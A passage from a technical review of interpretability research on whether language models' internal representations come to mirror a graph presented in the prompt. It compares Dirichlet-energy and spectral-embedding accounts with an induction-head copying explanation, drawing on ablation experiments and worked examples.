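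The map was also clearest in the middle layers of the random-walk model. The last two layers grouped nodes by the moves available from them, so the centre nodes formed one group and edge nodes with the same exits formed others. This grouping is all the model needs to choose a valid direction, but looking only at those layers would miss most of the grid.

### Maps that serve a choice of action

In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on many environments so that it could adapt to a new one in context. The model received a record of moves and rewards from an unfamiliar environment and had to pick the best action from a given location. In 5-by-5 grids, the activations for different locations were disorganised when the record was short and came to resemble the grid as the record grew longer. The same location also had similar activations in different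 environments, much as the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine would predict. When tested on shortcuts, the model took a direct route to a reward it had seen only at the end of a roundabout one in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% when actions were chosen at random.

Fang and Rajan propose that the model works out the positions of the start and the goal, calculates the angle from one to the other and moves in that direction. It did not seem to trace a route across its map, because it still chose correctly when they stopped it from attending to records of the locations in between. In the second layer, however, blocking the records near the start or the goal made its choices worse.

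The model apparently found a different solution in branching mazes. These mazes had 127 locations, and the best move was back towards the root at all but six of them. The model appeared to mark the records on the path from the root to the reward and otherwise move towards the root by default. Its activations matched the overall shape of the maze but not its finer details. What a model encodes may therefore depend on what its task requires, and a decoded map may contain more than the model uses to choose an action.

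Fang and Rajan represented the locations in these experiments with lists of random numbers that were correlated across space, so the input already contained some of the geometry. They report that using uncorrelated numbers did not meaningfully change the results.

### Building a network whose map can be read

Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, changed the transformer so that its map would be easy to extract. Their rooms had 300 locations and only four colours, and a patch of 16 locations appeared twice. After each observation, the network had to replace its activation $y$ with the nearest of 1,000 learned vectors, $d_1, \dots, d_{1000}$:

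$$\phi(y) = \arg\min_k \lVert y - d_k \rVert^2.$$

It then predicted the next colour from this one vector and the next action. Any information about the past had to pass through this discrete bottleneck, so each of the 1,000 codes could come to stand for a place. To extract the map without using the true layout, the researchers counted how often each action led from one code to another and kept the frequent transitions as links. A standard route-finding program could then plan on the resulting graph.

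Each planning problem was to find a route between two points on a long random walk. Following the walk took 300 moves, while the shortest route took about 11 on average. The table compares an ordinary transformer with two versions of the bottleneck. A map error of 0 means the extracted graph matches the room exactly.

| Model | Next colour correct | Found a shorter route than the walk's | Length of those routes, relative to the shortest | Map error |
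|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 | no map extracted |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict one step ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict three steps ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 | 0.12 |

All three models predicted the next colour about equally well, so prediction accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model has separated places that look the same. When the network predicted only one step ahead, the bottleneck could give the same code to two places whose neighbours had the same colours, which created links between places far apart in the real room. Predicting three steps ahead forced the network to distinguish more of these places.

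The ordinary transformer may have had a map even though it planned poor routes. Dedieu and colleagues had it plan by generating 100 random continuations and choosing among those that seemed to reach the goal, which is a poor way to plan even with a good internal map.

They also tested the bottleneck on rooms it had never seen. After training on enough other rooms, it mapped the new ones accurately, although the test set contained only four random walks in each. But the same groups of locations shared a colour in every room, and only the four colours changed. The weights could therefore contain most of the layout, and the walks would be needed only to show which colour each group had.

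### Why a general language model might work differently

The navigation models show that transformers can learn to encode positions and, in some cases, use them to choose actions, but their training made this unusually useful. A model trained on a million 4-by-4 grids can store the rules of grids in its weights and use the prompt to work out which name belongs where. General text provides no comparable training for inferring a grid from a list of words. The navigation models also received both observations and actions, whereas the walk through the word grid contains only words.

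A general language model has also learned many ways to predict text that don't involve maps. It could continue a walk by recalling earlier pairs of words, for example, with little need for coordinates. But text is full of family relations, routes and hierarchies, and learning to predict it could produce position codes or separate states for ambiguous words without any training on grids. Neither the successes nor the failures of small models settle what a general model does. Finding out requires giving the general model an unfamiliar graph and examining its activations.

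## Do a model's representations come to mirror a graph given in the prompt?

Park and colleagues gave a language model much the same experiment that Garvert, Dolan and Behrens had run on people, using words instead of pictures. They found that as the prompt gets longer, the model's average representations of the words become arranged like the hidden graph. Several measurements and replications support this finding. Their account of how it happens is more speculative, and they argue only weakly against the simpler explanation that the model copies links it has already seen.

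### Graphs made of ordinary words

The experiments used three kinds of graph: the 16-word grid, a ring of ten fruits and vegetables, and a 30-node honeycomb. The researchers placed the words at random on all three.

The prompt for the grid was a random walk, while the prompt for the ring was a series of randomly chosen pairs of neighbours, such as "apple banana" followed by "orange onion". In the ring prompt, words next to each other in the text could be misleading, because the last word of one pair and the first word of the next were usually not linked.

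Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over only the latest 50 tokens. This let them see how the model represented a word after 100, 400 or 1,400 words of context, without mixing in activations from the start of the prompt, when the model had seen almost none of the graph. Fifty steps of a walk can easily miss a word, so they ran one prompt starting from each node and pooled the results. Pooling is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but someone studying an ordinary document would have only one prompt.

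### How the picture changes with context and depth

After 200 words of the grid walk, a plot of the first two principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations shows little order. By 1,400 words, the grid is recognisable. The activations are taken after layer 26 of 32.

For the ring, "apple" and "orange" are close together in layer 6, as one would expect from their ordinary meanings. Around layer 26 they are nearly opposite each other, as they are on the ring, and the separation is clearer with more context. Early layers seem to represent mainly the words' usual meanings, and later layers their positions in the prompt's graph.

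The gaps in the plotted grid are wide in the middle and narrow at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk, which visits the four central words more often than the others. A random walk visits each node in proportion to its number of neighbours, so a central word appears about twice as often as a corner word.

Similar pictures appeared in four other models: Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. But the layer plotted ranged from 10 to 20 depending on the model, and in Llama-3.2-1B the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first and second. A researcher who knows there is a ring can keep looking until it turns up, but one who doesn't would need some other reason to choose that layer and those components.

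### Measuring the match with Dirichlet energy

A plot can't show how well the activations fit the graph across all 4,096 dimensions, so Park and colleagues also measured Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the representations of neighbouring nodes:

$$E_G(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \bar{h}_i - \bar{h}_j \rVert^2.$$

Here $H$ is the table of word averages, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are linked in the graph $G$ and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts every link twice.

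Suppose the word averages for a ring of four words, A-B-C-D, are at the corners of a unit square, in that order. Each of the four links joins adjacent corners, at a squared distance of 1. The energy counts each link twice, so it is 8. If B and C swap places, the links B-C and D-A still run along sides of the square, but A-B and C-D now run along its diagonals, at a squared distance of 2. The energy rises to $2 \times (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 12$. Only the assignment of words to points has changed, so the energy measures how well that assignment fits the ring.

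Shrinking the representations lowers the energy, however they are arranged. If every word had the same representation, the energy would be 0, the lowest possible value, but the representations would contain no information about the graph. Halving the sides of the square divides all its squared distances by four, so the correct arrangement would score 2 and the scrambled one 3. A small scrambled square would then appear to fit the ring better than a full-size correct one.

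Park and colleagues give two reasons to think that the representations did not collapse in this way. The words remain separate in the plots, and the model could hardly predict their different neighbours if it represented them all identically. The researchers also repeated the measurement after standardising the representations (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation). In the example, after each coordinate is standardised, the correct square has an energy of 32 and the scrambled one 48, whatever their original sizes.

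Energy fell as context grew under both measures, but the standardised results were noisier, especially for the ring. The standardised changes were also modest. In the plots for Llama-3.1-8B, standardised energy stays between roughly 0.09 and 0.13 on the grid and between 0.20 and 0.24 on the ring. Unstandardised energy on the grid varies much more proportionally, from about 0.01 to 0.05. Some of that larger drop may come from the words drawing closer together overall rather than from a better arrangement.

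Other groups have since repeated the basic finding. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports it for more models and graphs, including a 5-by-5 grid. It uses Dirichlet energy and a second measure, distance correlation, which rises as the representations come to match the graph. In some combinations of model and graph, the match formed early and then got worse as the prompt continued.

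*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested five types of graph on Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from Alibaba. It used a linear probe to predict from the activations whether two words were linked. The probe performed clearly better than chance, while the same probe given random numbers did not. So the links can be decoded, though the probe would also beat random numbers if the activations simply recorded which words had appeared together.

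### Why low energy produces a drawing of the graph

Energy adds up across dimensions, so we can calculate it one coordinate at a time. In the correct square, the first coordinates of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the second coordinates are 0, 0, 1, 1. Each list changes at two of the four links and has an energy of 4. Swapping B and C leaves the first list unchanged but turns the second into 0, 1, 0, 1, which changes at every link and has an energy of 8. Mathematicians call patterns that vary gradually across a graph smooth, or low-frequency, and patterns that flip between neighbours high-frequency.

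The smoothest possible patterns of a fixed length can be found one at a time, each perpendicular to the ones before. The first, $z^{(1)}$, gives every node the same value, so the next two, $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$, are the smoothest patterns that distinguish nodes. Using them as horizontal and vertical coordinates gives a spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing a graph from its list of links. This method draws the ring of four as a square with neighbours at adjacent corners, and the word grid as a grid.

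Park and colleagues proved a theorem that connects these drawings to PCA. It rests on a way of splitting up the energy:

$$E_G(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, E_G(u_k),$$

where $u_k$ is the pattern of values that the words take along the $k$-th direction and $\sigma_k$ is how large that pattern is. Suppose the representations must vary by certain minimum amounts, all different, in several perpendicular directions. The cheapest way to meet this requirement is to give the largest amount to the smoothest pattern, the next largest to the second smoothest, and so on. PCA then subtracts the mean, which removes the constant pattern $z^{(1)}$. What remains as the first two principal components is $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$, the spectral embedding.

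The measured components came close to this prediction on the grid and the ring. Their cosine similarity with the spectral embedding, where 1 means an identical direction, was about 0.95 for both components on the grid, and 0.94 and 0.93 on the ring. The match was weaker on the hexagonal lattice, at about 0.75.

The theorem also explains some of the unevenness in the plotted grid. In the exact spectral embedding of a 4-by-4 grid, the gap between the two middle columns is $\sqrt{2}$ times the gap between a middle column and the outer column next to it. The edges would therefore look compressed even if the walk had visited every word equally often.

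### What the theorem leaves open about mechanism

Park and colleagues go further and hypothesise that the model runs an energy minimisation process to find the structure of the data. The theorem assumes low energy and derives the picture from it, so it doesn't support this hypothesis. Any process that makes neighbouring words similar while keeping the words as a whole spread out will tend to produce the same picture. Their other evidence is that energy falls as the context grows, but this is the same observation expressed in numbers, and energy can fall without the model searching for a minimum.

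Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), two of whom were on the same team, later criticised the hypothesis in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They argue that falling energy is a consequence and not the cause. The hypothesis doesn't explain why a model would minimise energy, and a model that did so could easily reach zero by giving every word the same representation, which doesn't happen.

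For their alternative, they assume that attention in each layer averages a word's representation with those of its neighbours, earlier occurrences of the same word, the first token in the prompt, and all words in proportion to their frequency. They report that these four kinds of connection account for more than 70% of the attention in real models. They prove that, with enough context and layers, this repeated averaging leaves mainly the smooth patterns.

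The ring of four shows why. If each word's value is replaced with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 disappears in one step, because each value cancels against its neighbours. The smoother pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 only shrinks by half. Energy therefore falls as the high-frequency patterns disappear, but it doesn't have to reach zero, because the smooth ones survive. When Yang and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B, total energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose, as they had predicted. They attribute the rest of the compression at the grid's edges to attention giving frequent words more weight, which makes the averaging follow a version of the graph with stronger links between those words.

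They tested another prediction by replacing 1% of the steps in a walk with jumps to a random word. With a long enough context, the model's predictions no longer included these false links. This fits the theory, though a model that copied whatever had most often followed the current word would also ignore rare errors.

The theory assumes the attention pattern and doesn't explain why a word attends to its neighbours on a graph the model has never seen. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the pattern to attention heads that copy what followed earlier occurrences of the same word.

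### When the predictions improve

Park and colleagues measured whether the model had learned to follow the graph by adding up the probability it gave to all valid next words, a score they call rule-following accuracy. If the graph is a chain, apple-car-bird-water, and the current word is "car", the score is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird". A model that gave equal probability to the sixteen words in the graph, and none to any others, would score about 0.2 on the grid. A model could score 1 by putting all its probability on a single neighbour, so a perfect score does not show that it has learned the other neighbours.

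Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. In every model and task, Dirichlet energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast rise began, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. This order means that the geometry doesn't depend on the predictions already being good, but it doesn't show that the geometry causes the improvement. Both could result from more pairs of neighbours appearing in the prompt, with the geometry needing fewer pairs than the predictions.

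Park and colleagues located the transition by fitting two straight lines to accuracy plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples. It occurred at about 26 examples for the 16-word grid and about 13 for the ten-word ring. They repeated this on grids of up to 361 nodes and rings of up to 1,000. The transition came later in larger graphs, and for an $m \times m$ grid the transition point followed a power law in $m$.

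We can infer little from this regularity about what the model is doing. A fit made of two lines always has a corner, even if the underlying curve bends gradually. And a learner that had to see each word a fixed number of times would need a context proportional to the number of words, $m^2$, which is also a power law.

Park and colleagues suggest an analogy with bond percolation, in which links are added at random to a set of unconnected nodes. Small clusters form at first, and near a critical density a large connected cluster appears quite suddenly. While the known links leave the graph in separate pieces, any pattern that is constant within each piece has zero energy. The lowest-energy components would then show only which piece each word belongs to, and the layout could emerge only once the pieces had joined.

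They describe the analogy as loose. Their graphs are small, and a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by at least a factor of 100. The analogy also has a problem on the grid, where the model reads a single random walk. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the links crossed always form one connected piece. Separate clusters can form when the model reads random pairs instead.

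### Does the memorisation baseline rule out copying?

The simplest rival explanation of the predictions is that the model looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came next. Park and colleagues compared the model with what they call the memorisation solution, which scores 1 if the current node has already appeared in the context and 0 if it has not. With $n$ nodes sampled uniformly, the chance that a given node has appeared at least once in $l$ examples is

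$$p_{\text{seen}} = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

A stricter version requires two appearances. Neither curve matched the model's performance, which rose slowly and then quickly on both a 50-node ring and a 25-node grid, so the researchers concluded that memorisation cannot explain it.

The comparison rules out only a learner with perfect recall. It asks whether a node has been seen, not which of its links have. After a single visit to "milk", the baseline gets full marks for "milk" ever after, although the walk has shown at most two of its four links. A real copying mechanism could become more confident with each repetition. Suppose a copier gives a probability of $k/(k+4)$ to continuations it has seen when the current word has appeared $k$ times before. The rule is arbitrary, but it shows how far gradual copying can depart from both baselines. These are the expected scores on a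 25-node graph, using the same assumption of uniform sampling:

| Examples in context | Seen at least once | Seen at least twice | Gradual copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The gradual copier uses no information about the graph's layout, yet comparing it with the two baselines would wrongly rule out memorisation. The baseline is also too high for the ring. The formula counts "banana" as learned even if it has appeared only as the second word of a pair, where the next word starts a new pair and is usually not a neighbour.

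On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 nodes, the model generally did worse than both baselines. Park and colleagues say this may indicate a different underlying process. That is possible, but a model that copied imperfectly would also score below perfect recall. Rule-following accuracy can't show that the model does more than copy, because recalling one neighbour is enough for a perfect score.

In a later replication, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues interpret such baselines more cautiously. They tested predictions on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 word grids in models of 360 million to 3 billion weights. For their baseline, they counted how often the current word had already started a step in the actual walks, instead of using a formula. They say the resulting curves mark when copying becomes possible and are not upper bounds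 on how well a model could learn the graph.

### Moving a word to another place

If the model uses the coordinates in the plot, changing them should change its predictions. In an appendix, Park and colleagues tested this by changing the coordinates of the last word of the prompt. If that word was "apple", for example, they replaced its coordinates along the first two principal components with the average coordinates of another word, such as "sun", and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of "sun". The table gives the success rate over 1,000 prompts for each graph, using every other node in turn as the target.

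| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two components replaced | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components replaced | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| No change | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

Replacing the values along two or three of the 4,096 dimensions had a large effect, so later layers do use the components. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

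It is also unclear what the intervention changed, because each word has its own point on the plane. The coordinates therefore identify both the word and its place on the graph. Later layers might treat the altered activation as "sun" and then retrieve what followed "sun" earlier in the prompt. The predictions would then change in the same way even if the model did not use the distances between points. A third component helped on the ring and the grid, which slightly favours this explanation because two components are enough to draw either graph.

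### When the words already have an order

The random words in these experiments had no strong prior arrangement, but earlier research had found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a new ring that linked non-consecutive days, and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it.

The first two principal components still showed the ordinary calendar, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where Dirichlet energy measured against the new ring fell as the context grew. The model's predictions changed more completely than the principal components did. The predictions followed the calendar at first, quickly became less likely to do so, and followed the new ring after enough examples.

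Here the structure that most influenced the predictions was not the one that accounted for the most variance in the activations. Structure learned in training can make the word averages vary far more than structure picked up from the prompt, so PCA puts the trained structure first.

The same activations can also represent two structures from the prompt at once. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed random walks from two competing graphs. At intermediate proportions, they found both graphs in perpendicular sets of principal components.

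The researchers knew the new order of the weekdays, so they could recognise it in the third and fourth components. An analyst who did not know it would have found a clean ring in the first two components, correctly identified it as the calendar order, and had no obvious reason to look further.

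## Could copying neighbouring words produce the same picture?

In a random walk, the words just before and after any word are its neighbours on the graph. A model that only blended and copied adjacent words would therefore combine graph neighbours, whether or not it represented the whole graph. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post for the International Conference on Learning Representations, Arditi (2026) argues that these simple operations explain both of Park and colleagues' main results, the accurate predictions and the picture of the grid.

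### From "apple" to "bird"

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads, which together form an induction circuit, do this copying. Suppose the walk went from "apple" to "bird" early in the prompt and has just returned to "apple". When the model processed that "bird", a previous-token head attended to the position before it and copied information about "apple" into the activation at "bird". That activation then encoded both "bird" and the fact that "apple" came before it.

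At the second "apple", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, computes its query from the current word and its keys from the previous-token head's output. The query therefore matches the key at "bird", the word right after the first "apple". The value there encodes "bird", and adding it to the current residual stream raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

The key at "bird" must already contain "apple" when the induction head uses it, so this circuit needs at least two layers. If the walk has also gone from "apple" to "house", the induction head can divide its attention between the two positions, and the model predicts both words. The procedure is the same for any pair of words, so it works on an arrangement that never occurred in training.

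Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving a model the same string of random tokens twice. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict the second copy, so a head that attends to the token that came next in the first copy and makes it more likely must be using the repetition. They had strong causal evidence that such heads drive in-context learning in small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational evidence for large models. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers.

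### When copying first becomes possible

An induction circuit cannot help predict what follows a word until the walk has left that word at least once. In "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", no word repeats, so there is nothing to copy. If the walk instead begins "apple bird apple", copying gives a valid answer at the third word. The baseline curve in Kapl and colleagues' October 2026 replication shows this limit, averaged over 200 trials, each with a new arrangement of words.

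A model could score above this curve without a map. Links on the grid work in both directions, so the word before the current one is always a valid next word. A head that copied that previous word to the output would score perfectly, even on the first visit to a word. A real induction circuit may also improve more slowly than the curve. In Arditi's reproduction on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy took about 1,000 words to reach 0.90, although by then every link would typically have appeared many times.

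Kapl and colleagues removed heads on other tasks, but not on the grid task. Removing induction heads did the most harm to how much predictions improved over the course of an ordinary document. A different type of head mattered more for tasks learned from worked examples. Induction circuits therefore don't account for all in-context learning, and their role in the grid task needs to be tested separately.

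### Removing the heads

To find the relevant heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again, and computed two scores for each of the model's 1,024 heads. The induction score was the head's average attention, during the second copy, to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. The previous-token score was its average attention to the previous position. Arditi then set the outputs of the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads by each score to zero while the model read walks of 1,400 words.

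As a control, Arditi also removed 32 heads chosen at random from outside the top 32 on either list, and repeated this with four different sets. The accuracies below are approximate. Guessing evenly among the sixteen words would score about 0.2.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | not shown |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | not shown |
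| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | disrupted |

Removing the right 3% of the model's heads therefore destroys most of its ability to follow the graph. Without the top induction heads, accuracy still rises as the walk goes on, but without the top previous-token heads it levels off. This may be because weaker induction heads can partly replace the missing ones, but only if previous-token heads still supply the information they need.

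This is good evidence that the model depends on these heads. It is weaker evidence that they are sufficient, though the post's abstract claims they can fully explain performance. Testing sufficiency would require keeping the two groups of heads and disabling the others. Removing the top 32 induction heads also leaves accuracy at about twice the level of guessing, so either Arditi's removal missed some relevant heads or the model has another method.

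A related experiment gives some idea of the effect of a more thorough removal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing every induction head during a different sequence task reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance. A 3-billion-weight model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

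Removing a head also doesn't show how it contributed. Arditi ranked heads by how well they copied exact repeats, but Olsson and colleagues suspect that in large models the same heads also match words that are only similar. Setting a head's output to zero would remove both functions.

### Why the grid can survive when accuracy falls

Removing the top 32 induction heads lowers accuracy to about 0.40, but the plot still shows a grid, so the grid is not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads eliminates both the grid and most of the model's accuracy.

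Arditi concludes that the picture is a byproduct. In this account, previous-token heads supply the information that induction heads need, and that information also makes the representations of neighbouring words similar. The results fit this account well, but they would also fit a model in which induction heads use the grid to make their predictions. In that model, removing the induction heads would lower accuracy but leave the grid intact, while removing the previous-token heads that build the grid would damage both. Separating these possibilities requires removing the grid while leaving the heads in place.

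The judgement that the grid survived also comes from looking at two-dimensional plots. The post gives no Dirichlet energy for the altered models, so the grid may fit the graph less well than it appears to.

### A ring from nothing but blending

For the byproduct account to work, previous-token heads must be able to create the picture on their own. Each time "milk" appears, such a head adds some information about the preceding word, which is "bird", "house", "plane" or "sand". Averaging over many occurrences gives something like "milk" plus the average of its four neighbours. Arditi tested this without a language model. The test gave each of the sixteen words a random vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers and blended it once with its neighbours:

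$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)} e_j,$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. PCA found no pattern in the original vectors. After one round of blending, it produced a clear 4-by-4 grid.

A ring of six nodes is small enough to work through by hand. Give the nodes vectors $e_1,\dots,e_6$ of length one, all perpendicular to each other. Every pair is then at a squared distance of 2, so the vectors contain no trace of the ring. Now add half of each neighbour's vector, so that node 1 becomes $e_1 + \tfrac12 e_6 + \tfrac12 e_2$ and node 2 becomes $e_2 + \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac12 e_3$. Their difference is

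$$\tilde e_1 - \tilde e_2 = \tfrac12 e_1 - \tfrac12 e_2 + \tfrac12 e_6 - \tfrac12 e_3,$$

which has a squared length of $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Steps apart on the ring | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

After blending, nodes farther apart on the ring have vectors that are farther apart. Nodes two steps apart never appear next to each other, but their vectors end up closer than those of opposite nodes because they share a neighbour. Before blending, the six points spread equally in five directions, so any two of these directions contain 40% of the variance. Afterwards, the first two principal components contain 90% of it, and the points plotted along them form a regular hexagon.

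This plot can show differences in distance that are absent from the full vectors. One round of blending mixes each node's vector only with those of its immediate neighbours, so on a larger ring all pairs of nodes three or more steps apart have the same squared distance, 3. PCA still draws a ring of ten nodes as a circle, which places opposite nodes further apart than nodes three steps apart, although the two distances are equal in the full space. A test of whether activations encode long-range distances should therefore use the full vectors, not the plot.

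Blending might also explain why Kowalyshyn and colleagues found two competing graphs, a grid and a ring, in perpendicular sets of principal components. They present this as evidence against copying because they expected an induction circuit to produce a single blended representation. But principal components are always perpendicular. If some of a word's predecessors come from the grid and others from the ring, blending strengthens the smooth patterns of both graphs, and PCA can put these patterns in separate components.

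The blending account also predicts that each activation for "milk" should be shifted towards whichever word came just before it in the walk, such as "bird" or "sand". Arditi plotted the last 200 activations of a walk individually and found this pattern. Occurrences of the same word formed separate clusters according to the preceding word, and each cluster tended to lie between its own word's average activation and that of the preceding word.

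### What a real head copies

The worked example assumes that the head adds the neighbour's vector unchanged, but Arditi acknowledges that real heads don't do this. A real head adds $W_O W_V h_{t-1}$, where $h_{t-1}$ is the previous token's activation and the two matrices compress it and then expand it. In Llama-3.1-8B, what one head adds can vary in at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the head cannot pass on an exact copy.

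Suppose the head turns each neighbour's vector into a new vector of length one, perpendicular to all the originals and to the other new ones. Repeating the six-node calculation then gives squared distances of 3, 2.5 and 3 for nodes one, two and three steps apart. Neighbours are now as far apart as opposite nodes, the first principal component separates alternate nodes, and the familiar ring disappears. The activations still record every predecessor, so a suitable decoder could reconstruct the graph.

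Blending therefore produces a ring only if the copied information partly overlaps with the neighbour's own representation. It appears to, since the plot shows individual activations shifting towards the preceding word. This could be checked directly by applying the actual matrices of the leading previous-token heads to the word vectors and seeing whether a grid appears. The model also repeats such operations over many heads and layers, which one round of blending leaves out.

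### Why does the grid appear so late?

Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words. Arditi lists this delay as an open problem. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the averages covered about 800 activations (the latest 50 words of sixteen prompts) whether the model had read 200 words or 1,400, so the activations themselves must have changed. The delay there can't be explained by having too few occurrences of each word for a good average.

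Yang and colleagues offer a possible reason. The repeated averaging in their theory draws on earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours throughout the prompt, not only on the word just before it. Early in the walk there are few occurrences to average, so the result is noisy. They prove that the difference between a word's activation at position $k$ and its eventual value is at most $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. Going from 200 to 1,400 words reduces this bound by a factor of about 2.6. Each layer also averages the output of the layer below, which is itself noisy early in the walk.

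Repeated averaging over layers may also explain why the grid is clearest late in the model. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so one round of averaging has only a limited effect. In the six-node ring, if each layer gives a quarter of its attention to earlier occurrences of the same word and a quarter to its neighbours, it multiplies the smooth pattern that produces the ring shape by 1.375. The pattern that alternates between nodes stays the same size. After ten layers, the smooth pattern is about 24 times its original size.

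Unlike a single round of blending, the theory gives a reason for gradual improvement. It doesn't predict when the grid should appear, because the theorem leaves the constants unspecified. Induction heads could supply the attention to neighbours that the theory assumes.

However, the theory does not fully fit the head-removal results. Its neighbour connections must spread attention over all of a word's neighbours in proportion to how often they occur. An induction head can do roughly that, but a previous-token head gives all its attention to a single word. The theory therefore describes induction heads better than previous-token heads, even though removing previous-token heads disrupted the grid and removing induction heads left it in place. Under the theory, all activations for a word should also converge to one vector, but Arditi found them in separate clusters, one for each preceding word,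 near the end of a 1,400-word walk. Averaging over a word's occurrences hides this difference, which may be why both accounts predict the same grid.

The theory's match with real attention patterns doesn't settle the question either. On the grid, a word and its neighbours make up about a quarter of all positions anyway. Yang and colleagues also count attention to the first token, which carries no information about neighbours, and they treat attention to the preceding word as a neighbour connection, even though it isn't spread out as the theorem requires.

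### Taking away the grid and leaving the heads

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the grid experiment and then removed the grid from the activations. To do this, Ransome first checked whether the grid always occupies the same directions. The directions were nearly the same across ten walks with the same words in the same places, but barely related when the same words moved to new places.

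Ransome had not expected this, but blending explains it. If the grid is made of word vectors combined according to their places, moving the words changes the combination. A position code like the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine's would have stayed the same. Weaker components might still contain a shared code, but it does not seem to produce the main picture.

Ransome then combined the grid directions from the ten walks into three dimensions and removed them while the model read ten new prompts with the same arrangement. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7%. With the top 32 previous-token heads disabled, accuracy was 28%, and removing the grid dimensions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% Ransome gives for chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model predict, though not all of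 it.

The experiment is evidence that the grid dimensions affect predictions. But like the coordinates that Park and colleagues replaced, these dimensions also help to distinguish one word from another, so removing them could make an induction head retrieve the wrong continuations. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 are a weak control because they contain almost none of the differences between the words. A stronger control would remove three dimensions that separate the words just as well but do not follow the grid. If accuracy fell by the same amount, the drop would come from confusing the words, and their arrangement in a grid would be incidental.

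## Do models infer nodes and links they have never seen?

Copying word pairs and blending neighbouring words both depend on pairs in the prompt, so testing models on unseen links is the clearest way to separate inference from recall, though a fair test is difficult to design.

A link that never appears in a long walk seems to be blocked, so Mark and colleagues showed people isolated pairs instead of walks. On the word grid, a 1,400-word walk would normally cross the link between "milk" and "sand" about 58 times. If researchers removed every crossing, a model that failed to predict "sand" after "milk" might still have understood the graph.

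In another approach, Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a grid prompt and a ring prompt that ended on the same word, then replaced the last activation in the ring prompt with the one from the grid prompt. When they did this at layer 26 or later, the model favoured the word's grid neighbours, including those that had never appeared next to it in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt was a 1,400-word walk that would normally have shown those links dozens of times, and by layer 26 its activation could already contain predictions copied from that walk.

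### New routes made of familiar pairs

Hosseini, Li and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. In their first task, the prompt contained a random walk on a 6-by-6 grid of unrelated words and then a five-word test walk. The test walk followed the grid's links, but none of its four-word runs had occurred earlier in the prompt.

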